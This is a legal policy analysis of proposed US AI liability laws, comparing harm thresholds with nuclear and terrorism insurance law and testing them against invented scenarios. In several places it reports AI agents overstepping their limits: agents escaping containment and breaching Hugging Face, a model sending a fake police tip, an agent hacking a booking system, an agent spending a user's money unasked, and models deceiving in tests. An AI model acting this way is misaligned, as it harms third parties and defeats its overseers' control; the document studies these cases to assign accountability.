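A "should have known" standard is ordinary in a lawsuit for damages but harsh in criminal law, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Two days before the announcement, Hawley described a more lenient plan to make companies liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A developer that never thought about containment might escape liability under a "reckless design" standard but not under a "should have known" standard.

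Representative Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act covers harm that agents cause to third parties, not only hacking. It was released on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that those harmed could seek damages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Under this rule, Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused a loss that the law recognises, and would not need the timeline of ignored alerts.

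The SAFE AI Act, which is also a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Like Rhode Island's S0358, it is aimed at harm to people who were not using the model. Its reach would depend partly on whose intentions count. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. The hospital could therefore sue the developer if the developer's intentions count, but not if the user's do.

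Two smaller incidents show how the proposals differ. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The Hawley–Murphy bill would not cover this because it is not hacking, but someone whom the police wrongly questioned might have a claim under the other two drafts. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. If this had happened in the United States, all three proposals might apply in principle, although losing a place in a class would hardly justify a lawsuit.

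None of the three would help Sewell Setzer's family much. He was the chatbot's user, not a third party, and the chatbot did not hack anything. Defining harm by how it happens avoids the need for a numerical threshold, but such a definition can cover a lost place in a fitness class and exclude a death like his.

Ohm suggested a different combination, which LaCasse describes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Congress would amend the CFAA so that victims could sue AI developers and deployers over cyberattacks by their agents, and would impose strict liability where a cyber incident caused serious physical injury or death. Strict liability would be reserved for the worst injuries, but would not require 50 or 100 of them. Hugging Face could sue under the amended CFAA, but strict liability would not apply to its case.

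### Can existing liability law do the job?

The Trump administration has mostly argued that new rules are unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He also opposed a liability exemption that he said AI companies wanted. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

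This position accepts a broad duty but rejects a new statute to define it. Ohm partly agrees. He told senators that the common law can apply old principles to new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could both be used against AI companies. But he also asked Congress for strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without it, victims would have to prove negligence while the industry's safety standards are still developing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

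Proving negligence may not require expert knowledge of how a model works. Anat Lior compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from what happened. A judge might similarly infer from the escape of hundreds of agents that their developer's containment was inadequate. Developers would answer that even good containment sometimes fails.

It is also unsettled who should pay when one company builds a model and another uses it. The Hugging Face case does not raise this question because OpenAI both built and used the model. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. As more businesses deploy agents, victims may have to sue both companies and wait for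 a court to divide the blame.

Criminal enforcement looks less certain than Trump's statement suggests. FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a standard that would exclude every company in the table above.

Liability also depends on victims knowing whom to sue. On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies they must disclose incidents immediately, but it did not specify the consequences of not doing so. OpenAI probably had no legal obligation to disclose the German wiki or RubyGems incidents, according to Newsroom America, and it did not do so until outside researchers uncovered them. Until then, the wiki's owners could have had a valid negligence claim without knowing that OpenAI was the company to sue.

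## Nuclear and terrorism law: catastrophe thresholds tested by real events

No court has yet had to decide whether an AI incident passed a catastrophic threshold, but officials have applied such thresholds to real disasters under two older American laws. Regulators found that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not meet the threshold in the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which the Treasury considered under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), did not qualify either.

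### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors when one accident could lead to enormous claims. Insurers would cover only $60 million. According to a draft 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped liability at the combined $560 million.

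The industry now pays for almost all of this protection. Reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Liability is capped at the total from these sources, about $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything more. Critics call the cap a subsidy, since the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid.

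The insurance has no minimum loss. Between 1957 and 2018, people filed claims over 243 alleged incidents, and insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses.

In 1966 Congress added a threshold for the worst accidents, because many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove carelessness. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator must waive the defences that it was careful or that a victim contributed to the injury, and victims get more time to sue. They must still prove that the accident injured them and how much they lost. The ARCH Act's strict liability for AI catastrophes works in much the same way.

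An accident must pass two tests to qualify. *Criterion I* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a substantial release of radiation outside the plant. The NRC must find one of these:

- Someone outside the plant received, or could have received, a dose above a set level. The levels include 20 rems for the whole body, 30 for the thyroid and 60 for the skin.
- Radioactive contamination exceeded set levels over at least 100 square metres of land outside the plant.

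The eCFR's *Criterion II* requires substantial damage outside the plant, which means any one of these:

- Five people died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury.
- One person lost at least $2.5 million, or everyone together lost at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people lost $5,000 or more each, and total losses reached $1 million.

These numbers are far lower than SB 53's 50 casualties or $1 billion. The NRC has left its dollar figures unchanged since 1968, when $5 million was worth more than $40 million in today's money. Inflation has therefore made the financial test much easier to meet, and it would do the same to any AI threshold set in dollars.

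### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to melt down. The governor advised nearby pregnant women and families with young children to leave. In July, the NRC began considering whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It appointed a staff panel, held a public hearing and extended its deadline twice. It announced its decision on April 16, 1980, more than a year after the accident.

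The NRC (1980) found that too little radiation had escaped to meet Criterion I. The highest dose anyone outside the plant received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than a 250th of the criterion's whole-body level. The panel found that even a hypothetical person who constantly moved to wherever the radiation was strongest would have received a dose well below the criterion's levels. Lawyers for local residents argued that a child who stayed downwind at the plant boundary for 43 days could have reached the thyroid level, but the NRC rejected this scenario as unrealistic.

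The NRC made no finding on damage, since an accident had to pass both tests. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which the NRC thought nobody could estimate without long litigation. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that a substantial release of radiation had not caused. Insurers eventually paid claimants about $42 million, more than eight times the $5 million in Criterion II. Some of that might not have counted, but the total suggests that the radiation test was a greater obstacle than the amount of the losses.

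The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a model escapes from its developer, and banks shut down their payment systems for a week as a precaution. If the model never attacks them, a court applying SB 53 would have to decide whether the escape or the banks' own caution caused their losses.

The NRC acknowledged that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense of the word and said it would re-examine its criteria. The residents could not appeal because Congress had barred judicial review of the decision. In October 2000 the NRC rejected a 1979 petition to declare an extraordinary occurrence, according to Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). The damage figures are still the same today.

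### What victims received, and what Congress changed

Residents still had a remedy despite the decision. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses, for which negligence law often gives no damages. The accident cost the insurers about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

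People who blamed the accident for their cancers had less success. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a group of test claimants because they lacked sufficient evidence of radiation exposure. Declaring an extraordinary occurrence would not have helped them, since victims must prove causation either way.

In 1988 Congress kept the threshold for waiving defences but stopped using it to decide which cases could go to federal court. Federal courts had previously had special jurisdiction only over claims from extraordinary nuclear occurrences, and Congress extended it to claims from any nuclear incident, as the Supreme Court explained in *El Paso Natural Gas v. Neztsosie* (1999). One court can now hear all the claims from an accident together, however small the accident. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, counts this among the Act's benefits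 to the public.

The 1988 law also set out a process for planning compensation when losses might exceed the cap, and limited each reactor's contribution to $10 million a year. The yearly limit, which Congress has since raised, protects reactor owners' finances but could delay payments to victims.

### Why the Treasury never certified the Boston bombing

Insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to share their losses from a certified attack. In 2013, an attack could be certified only if the Treasury secretary, the secretary of state and the attorney general agreed that it was intended to coerce the public or the government and had caused at least $5 million in insured losses. Even after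 certification, the government now pays only if losses exceed $200 million.

The Boston bombing killed three people and injured more than 260 (Insurance Journal, 2023), and President Obama called it an act of terrorism. But *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts the insured losses at $2.1 million, less than half the minimum. That figure covers commercial property and casualty insurance, not health or life insurance, so most of the human harm did not count toward the minimum.

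The Treasury reviewed the bombing internally but never told the public that it was doing so or why it stopped. In September 2014, 17 months after the attack, a spokesperson said only that the secretary "has not determined" that it was an act of terrorism. As Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) pointed out, that was different from ruling that it wasn't one. The law set no deadline for a decision, whereas Britain gives its Treasury 21 days to decide once the administrator of its terrorism insurance scheme requests a review.

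This silence created problems for businesses with and without terrorism cover. Policies that covered terrorism typically paid only for certified acts. Perry Geyer, whose recording studio lost thousands of dollars in cancelled sessions, told WGBH he had been sure his terrorism insurance would pay. Businesses without terrorism cover worried that certification could lead insurers to deny their claims, because their ordinary policies generally excluded terrorism, as the risk managers' association RIMS explained in a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2023). Most claimants were in this second group, since fewer than 14% of about 160 commercial claims came from businesses with separate terrorism cover.

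Certification might therefore have left most affected businesses worse off. Illinois's SB 3444 would likewise have taken negligence claims away from victims of the largest AI disasters.

### Deciding whether an AI incident qualifies

The AI proposals differ in who would decide whether an incident had passed the threshold. The ARCH Act leaves that decision to the courts. Courts would hear evidence from both sides and their decisions could be appealed, but counting the deaths could take years. An official could decide sooner, though neither American example was quick. A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving an official a deadline, requiring published reasons and allowing an appeal.

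Gathering evidence would probably take longer for an AI incident than for a reactor accident. The NRC had radiation measurements from around the plant and still needed a year. After a cyberattack, investigators may have to search thousands of companies' computers to learn what was lost, and then establish which model was responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that if an insurance scheme covered AI incidents, parties could dispute what counts as an incident.

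Price-Anderson partly allows for late evidence by letting the NRC count damage that people will probably suffer. The ARCH Act could use a similar rule. If 90 people had died and doctors expected more of the injured to die, families would not have to wait for a hundredth death. But some harms are hard to estimate, as the NRC found when it tried to value mental suffering.

### Liability thresholds and safety limits

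The nuclear and terrorism thresholds take effect after a disaster and change how people recover their losses. They do not define how careful anyone must be beforehand, so they are closer to the ARCH Act and SB 3444 than to SB 1047's duty of care.

A nuclear operator's safety duties begin far below the threshold for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. NRC rules generally limit the dose a plant may give any member of the public to 0.1 rem a year, a 200th of the whole-body level in Criterion I. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explains that the ordinary limits are unsuitable for identifying such an occurrence because regulators set them cautiously and for other purposes.

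Nuclear law therefore gives little support to the idea that a duty of care should begin only at catastrophe, but it does show that a regulator can specialise in one kind of danger. The NRC's radiation rules cover small leaks as well as meltdowns, while a visitor who slips on a wet floor at a power plant relies on ordinary negligence law. An AI law based on those rules might cover even a small unauthorised cyberattack by a model but leave suicides linked to chatbots to other laws.

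### Trout's case for the nuclear precedent

Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that governments should adapt much of the nuclear scheme to AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposes that developers of frontier models be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap. They alone would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout's employer works on insuring AI risks and could benefit from such a requirement, though he says it did not fund his research.

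His definition includes events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. An equivalent nuclear rule might have covered Three Mile Island. For AI, the definition might cover the Hugging Face breach if the same agents could easily have shut down hospitals. Hugging Face could then recover its losses without proving that OpenAI was careless. But someone would have to judge what had nearly happened, which is harder than measuring actual damage.

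Trout thinks compulsory insurance would also make developers more careful, because they would pay for risk through their premiums before an accident. Nuclear insurers inspect reactors and can charge more for those with worse safety ratings. They also seem to have judged the danger well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a 1981 study that found premiums implied one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated one every 20,000 years. Later accident data supported the insurers.

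The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that private insurers could price the largest losses, because they cover only the first $500 million of damage at a site under a $16.3 billion scheme. AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. Trout himself finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they recognise but failed to anticipate losses on the scale of September 11. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear.

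Insurers may also spend money on avoiding liability instead of reducing harm. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that this has sometimes happened in cyber insurance, where insurers' lawyers have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. He wants disclosure rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that insurers gain less from hiding evidence of negligence. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a slower approach, in which the government builds an AI incident database to give insurers the data they lack and Congress prepares a nuclear-style scheme in stages.

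Trout would limit compulsory insurance to catastrophes because he thinks competition already gives companies some reason to avoid smaller accidents that hurt their customers. That is less convincing for chatbots, since a parent who does not know what a chatbot is telling a child has no reason to switch to a safer one. Price-Anderson itself covers small claims as well as large ones. Trout's argument is also about which risks developers should have to insure, so a legislature could require insurance only for AI catastrophes and still keep a duty of care that covers a single death.

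## The same harms under each definition

Three Mile Island failed the nuclear test on radiation, and the Boston bombing fell short on insured losses. Definitions of AI harm can exclude a serious event for equally specific reasons. Seven invented events make the differences easier to see:

- **Suicide.** A man dies by suicide after months of daily conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him.
- **Gas attack.** An AI agent breaks into a factory's controls without anyone telling it to and releases toxic gas, seriously injuring 60 people.
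- **Unconnected deaths.** Within twelve months, 120 people die because of unrelated mistakes by one developer's models, such as wrong drug doses.
- **Grid attack.** A model acting on its own hacks a power grid and does $700 million of damage to equipment. Nobody is hurt.
- **Fraud.** Thousands of businesses use the same sales agent, which lies to customers without instructions to do so. A million customers lose $2,000 each, or $2 billion in total.
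- **Fake image.** A user asks a model for a fake sexual image of a colleague and sends it around her office.
- **Hiring.** An employer uses a model to rank job applicants. It marks down a qualified woman because of her sex, and she doesn't get the job.

We assume one developer trained all the models and that they are large enough for every law to apply. We also assume the developer was careless but not reckless and had published the documents SB 3444 specifies. The table gives the result for each event and the words that decide it.

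| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 3444 | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What coverage means | Precaution duty | Disclosure duty | Immunity for the developer | Damages without proof of carelessness | Damages, usually with proof of carelessness or a defect |
| Suicide | Not covered: "mass casualties" | Not covered: "more than 50 people" | Not covered: "100 or more people" | Not covered: "one hundred (100) or more persons" | Covered: "death" |
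| Gas attack | Uncertain: "mass casualties" | Covered: "more than 50 people" | Not covered: "100 or more people" | Not covered: "five hundred (500) or more persons" | Covered: "physical injury" |
| Unconnected deaths | Uncertain: "comparable severity" | Not covered: "single incident" | Uncertain: "criminal offense" | Covered: "any twelve (12) month period" | Covered: "death" |
| Grid attack | Covered: "critical infrastructure" | Not covered: "more than one billion dollars" | Not covered: "at least $1,000,000,000" | Covered: "significant disruption" | Uncertain: "an individual" |
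| Fraud | Uncertain: "engaging in conduct" | Uncertain: "single incident" | Covered: "rights in property" | Uncertain: "damage to property" | Covered: "financial or reputational injury" |
| Fake image | Not covered: "mass casualties" | Not covered: "serious injury" | Not covered: "serious injury" | Not covered: "physical injury" | Covered: "emotional distress" |
| Hiring | Not covered: "comparable severity" | Not covered: "loss of, property" | Not covered: "rights in property" | Not covered: "damage to property" | Uncertain: "financial or reputational injury" |

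In the SB 1047 and SB 53 columns, "covered" means the developer had to prepare for events of that kind or publish plans about them. In the SB 3444 column, "not covered" is better for victims, because they keep whatever claims they already have.

### Where a few words change the result

Of the four narrow definitions, only SB 53's clearly covers the gas attack, but that coverage brings the injured people no money. SB 3444 would not affect their negligence claims because fewer than 100 people were injured. Under the ARCH Act, they would still have to prove negligence because fewer than 500 were injured.

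To gain immunity under SB 3444 for the unconnected deaths, the developer would have to argue in court that each death resulted from conduct by its own models that would be a crime if a human did it. A nurse who misreads a label and gives the wrong dose usually hasn't committed a crime. The bill includes crimes that require only negligence, so some of the deaths might qualify, but the developer would need 100 of the 120 to do so.

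The damage from the grid attack exceeds SB 1047's $500 million threshold but not the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and SB 3444. The ARCH Act sets no dollar threshold for infrastructure harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill also lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties, normally up to $5 million per violation but without a cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't specify which losses from a grid failure count. A shop that closed for a day could argue that strict liability for "all catastrophic harm" covers its lost sales, and the developer could reply that the usual limits on claims for purely economic loss still apply.

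If courts decide that companies cannot sue under the AI LEAD Act (a U.S. Senate bill), a household could use it to claim for spoiled food, but the power company could not use it to claim for $700 million of wrecked equipment. Attorneys general could not use it to recover the company's loss either, because the bill lets them recover damages only on behalf of individuals.

The fraud is the hardest event to classify. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", but for the fraud to qualify, a court would have to treat a million sales conversations as one incident. The ARCH Act counts only "damage to property", and the customers' money is intact in someone else's account. A court might read "damage" broadly to help the victims, but the developer would have a serious argument that a $2 billion fraud falls outside the Act. SB 3444's phrase "damages to rights in property" fits stolen money better,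 and the bill also has no single-incident rule, so the developer would probably be immune under it.

### What narrow definitions leave out

The grid attack falls outside SB 53 only because the damage is too small. It meets the other conditions: it is a cyberattack, the model acted without oversight, and everything happened at once. SB 53 would therefore cover it if the threshold were $500 million. The gas attack is also too small for the ARCH Act to cover.

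SB 53 would exclude the unconnected deaths at any threshold above one, because each death is a separate incident. A rule that counted them together could bring the total above 50, but most would still fall outside SB 53's limits on how harm happens, because a wrong drug dose is not a weapon, a cyberattack or a listed crime.

Those limits on how the harm is caused can also exclude an event that is large enough to qualify. If a hacker had directed the agent that released the gas, the same 60 people would have suffered the same injuries, but SB 53 would probably no longer cover them. The ARCH Act has no such limit and relies on its numerical thresholds to exclude ordinary accidents.

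Most narrow definitions leave out the kinds of loss caused by the fake image and the hiring decision, so they would not cover these harms even if there were many more victims. Suppose a model produced fake sexual images of 100,000 real people in a week. SB 53, SB 3444 and the ARCH Act would still exclude the humiliation, because they count only deaths, injuries and property losses. The catch-all in California's SB 1047 gives the victims a slightly better argument, but a court would have to decide that mass humiliation was a grave harm to "public safety and security" comparable to a weapons attack.

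### What broad duties leave out

Ordinary negligence law could help the power company, the people injured by the gas and the families of those who died, but probably not the fraud victims or the woman in the fake image. The AI LEAD Act covers their losses too. It does not mention discrimination, so the rejected applicant would have to present her lost salary as a financial injury and prove careless design or another of the Act's grounds for liability.

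Many anti-discrimination statutes apply mainly to employers, landlords and lenders, not to the companies that supply their software, but this is changing. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant sue a maker of hiring software on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

Broad duties also work poorly when many people each suffer a small loss. A fraud victim who lost $2,000 would spend more than that on a trial. A class action could combine the claims, but courts often reject them in fraud cases if each person relied on a different statement, and the sales agent told each customer something different. A state attorney general could recover the money for the victims under the AI LEAD Act.

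Even deaths can be hard to trace to a careless company if they are a small addition to a large number. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users would die by suicide in a year whatever the company did, and a careless design change causes 100 more deaths. A family that knows only these figures can show a 9% chance (100 ÷ 1,100) that the change caused its relative's death, but a civil claimant normally has to show more than 50%. Unless saved conversations or other evidence identify the additional deaths, all 1,100 families could lose. The ARCH Act would not solve this, because it also requires proof of causation.

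### Colorado's rule on biased decisions

A law can also cover harms based on their kind rather than their size. In 2024 Colorado passed a law giving both developers and deployers (businesses that use an AI system) a duty of care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". A single biased decision could fall under this duty. CFO Dive, a business news site, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague.

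Colorado has since abandoned that duty. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit, which was still pending in May, delays it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists other requirements the legislature removed, including risk management programmes and impact assessments.

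Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. The rejected applicant would receive an explanation within 30 days and could ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that was commercially reasonable. The developer would have to tell the employer about the model's known risks and limitations, but only if it had marketed, configured or licensed the model for such decisions. If a manager pasted CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot's developer would probably have no such obligation.

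Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act confirms that a developer can be liable under that law. The court would divide fault between the developer and the employer. If her damages were $50,000 and the developer was 40% at fault, the developer would normally owe $20,000. It would owe nothing under this provision if the employer had used the model in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

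Colorado's experience suggests that when a law covers a particular kind of harm, no one has to count victims, but people still argue over definitions. Companies complained about the definition of "algorithmic discrimination", and critics could make much the same complaint about "distortion of a person's behavior" in the AI LEAD Act.

### Ramakrishnan's repair for economic and emotional harm

Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries. In his example, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds someone without being told to. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who carelessly prepared an audit report were not liable in negligence to a lender that relied on it and lost money. By the same reasoning, the developer would not be liable in negligence to the person the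 model defrauded.

He compares this to a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts talking about the markets. Few people would make the trader pay those who followed the parrot's tips. Negligence law treats this case like that of a company that carelessly releases a model that lies to people for money, though the two seem very different.

Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, developers would have to take reasonable care not to create or release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs such as deceit) if a human did them. Ramakrishnan does not propose a general duty to avoid economic loss or distress. A general duty to avoid distress could make a company liable for retiring a popular chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, a loss some users described as grief. Similarly, a programming teacher could be liable for a student who later became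 a criminal if there were a general duty not to enable fraud.

He argues, among other things, that developers have promised governments, including the US government, to guard against such behaviour, but he concedes that a victim could hardly show that she had relied on those promises. A better argument comes from *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who had defrauded them. Their loss was purely economic, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. A developer has an even closer connection to its model, because it made the model. The developer may have had less warning about that particular model, though Ramakrishnan notes that researchers have already seen frontier models deceive people in tests.

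Ramakrishnan's proposal would help many of the million fraud victims if they could show that the developer was careless and that they had reasonably believed the sales agent. He leaves open whether people who believed an obvious lie should recover too. His approach also limits who can recover, and the California Supreme Court could not find such a limit in the gas leak case. A fraud has identifiable victims, so a court could compensate the customers who believed the lies without compensating every shop where they would have spent the money.

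A child who received sexualised messages could sue as well, and perhaps Hugging Face could too. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend money to investigate and protect the database. He thinks courts could base a duty on the federal hacking statute. A claim over the fake image is less certain because a human user asked for it, but a person who knowingly made such an image on request might also commit a tort or a crime. The proposal would help the rejected applicant least, since a biased ranking may be produced without any intent to discriminate and is not usually a crime.

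Paul Ohm's comparison between agents and employees suggests a simpler rule, that developers should pay whenever their models commit the equivalent of a tort. Ramakrishnan objects that this would judge the model's behaviour when the issue is the developer's. Suppose a user tells one chatbot that he is suicidal, and a week later a different chatbot from the same company gives him dangerous information. The second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation, so it may have behaved reasonably, but the company could still have been careless not to pass the warning on.

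Ramakrishnan's other proposal, a malfunction doctrine, would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. Many states already have a similar rule for defective products. Ramakrishnan wants one for negligence partly because independent experts are hard to find. Many experts used to work for AI companies, depend on them for access to models, or may own shares in them.

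The doctrine would help the family of the man whose chatbot encouraged his suicide, though they would still have to prove that he would otherwise have lived. It would help them less if the chatbot had only failed to notice his distress. Ordinary wrong answers are the hardest to classify. The woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin could say that she expected safe advice, and the developer could point to its notice that the chatbot makes mistakes.

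Every widely used model will sometimes behave badly, so the doctrine could also send many careful developers to trial. Juries might then treat the injury itself as proof of carelessness, which would bring the rule close to strict liability. That risk seems acceptable when a model encourages suicide or attacks a factory, because the developer has the test records and can explain its own conduct, but it is harder to accept for every mistaken answer about a drug.

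### When nobody foresaw what the model would do

A developer may also argue that it could not have foreseen its model's behaviour. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes an agent that controls a home's appliances and starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. Suppose the agent mistook a recipe in an email for an instruction. The resident would say that software in control of a stove could foreseeably start a fire, while the developer would say that nobody could have predicted the confusion over the email. Both descriptions are accurate, and the case may depend on which one the court uses.

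Most states still let judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Many judges ask whether the particular accident was foreseeable, which favours the developer.

Abungu, who is affiliated with LawAI, wants courts in those states to accept as a general rule that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). States whose law already favours claimants on this point would keep that law. Juries would still examine the details of each case when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote from the developer's conduct.

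His main argument is that developers choose to make models unpredictable. They use complex neural networks because these perform better than simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow, and they let agents act without human approval because agents are more useful that way. He argues that a company that makes these choices should not be able to avoid liability by saying its product was unpredictable.

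This argument is only partly convincing for the models themselves. Abungu mentions decision trees as a more transparent alternative, but a decision tree cannot hold a conversation or write software, so choosing one would often mean not building the product. The argument is stronger for autonomy, because a developer can require a human to approve dangerous actions, such as turning on a stove at night, without changing the underlying model.

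In states that now use the stricter test, the rule would help the people injured in the gas attack reach a jury. They would still have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The fraud victims and the rejected applicant would gain nothing, because Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury. The families in the chatbot suicide cases need the rule less, because OpenAI has published estimates of how many users may be suicidal. The break-ins of 2026 also make the general rule easier to defend, because developers now know that agents may attack outsiders.

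Statutes can have the same problem. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a developer could argue that it had no reason to plan for a kind of attack that nobody had imagined. A careless-design claim under the AI LEAD Act has the same weakness, but a defect claim requires only that the product's use or misuse was foreseeable. The resident whose stove caught fire could meet that test if she had used the agent normally, although she would still have to prove that the agent was defective. The ARCH Act rules out the defence that a model acted unexpectedly, but she could rely on it only if the developer's models had caused enough harm to count as a catastrophe within the same twelve months.

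## Effects on the number of lawsuits and on developers' precautions

A duty that covers individual injuries gives far more people grounds to sue than one that covers only catastrophes. Opponents of a broad duty argue that it would bring too many lawsuits. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give some of them bad advice every day, and even a claim that fails costs money to defend. Developers might settle weak claims, raise prices or withdraw useful products. Supporters answer that companies that have to pay for small harms will also take more care to prevent large ones. The evidence only partly supports each argument.

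### What else affects the number of lawsuits

The number of lawsuits depends partly on who may sue. Title I of Senator Blackburn's draft covers any foreseeable harm to a chatbot's users, but only public officials could enforce it, so it might lead to a handful of cases a year. The ARCH Act covers only catastrophes, but a disaster that killed 100 people could lead to 100 suits by their families. The developer could also dispute whether the hundredth death counted toward the Act's threshold for a catastrophe, an argument that could not arise under a duty covering all foreseeable harms.

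The amount at stake also affects whether people sue. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. A broad duty might cover that loss, but hardly anyone would sue over it. American injury lawyers usually take a share of what their clients win, so they look for cases with large damages. People with small losses need a cheaper forum. Haykel also mentions Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about a discount for bereaved passengers. He won his case in 2024 at a Canadian tribunal that handles small claims.

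Class actions reduce the number of lawsuits by combining many people's claims into one. In January 2026, only six federal actions were pending over refunds from the ticket seller StubHub, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Pending MDL Dockets By District January 5 2026* (2026). Courts seldom allow class actions for personal injuries, because each person's injury may have a different cause.

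Whatever harms a law covers, the need to prove causation also discourages many claims, as do contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. If courts interpreted the AI LEAD Act's ban on waiving users' rights as a ban on arbitration clauses, the Act could lead to many more suits for a reason unrelated to its definition of harm.

### Europe's €500 threshold

European lawmakers have used a harm threshold to limit litigation, though a very low one. A 1985 directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. People can claim for any death or injury, but for property damage only if it exceeds €500. According to the directive's preamble, the threshold is there to avoid "litigation in an excessive number of cases".

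In a 2002 case against Greece, the EU's Court of Justice held that people with losses below the threshold had to use ordinary contract or tort law, according to a summary on Lexploria. If a faulty charger destroyed a €400 phone, the owner could still try to sue the shop for breach of contract or the manufacturer for carelessness.

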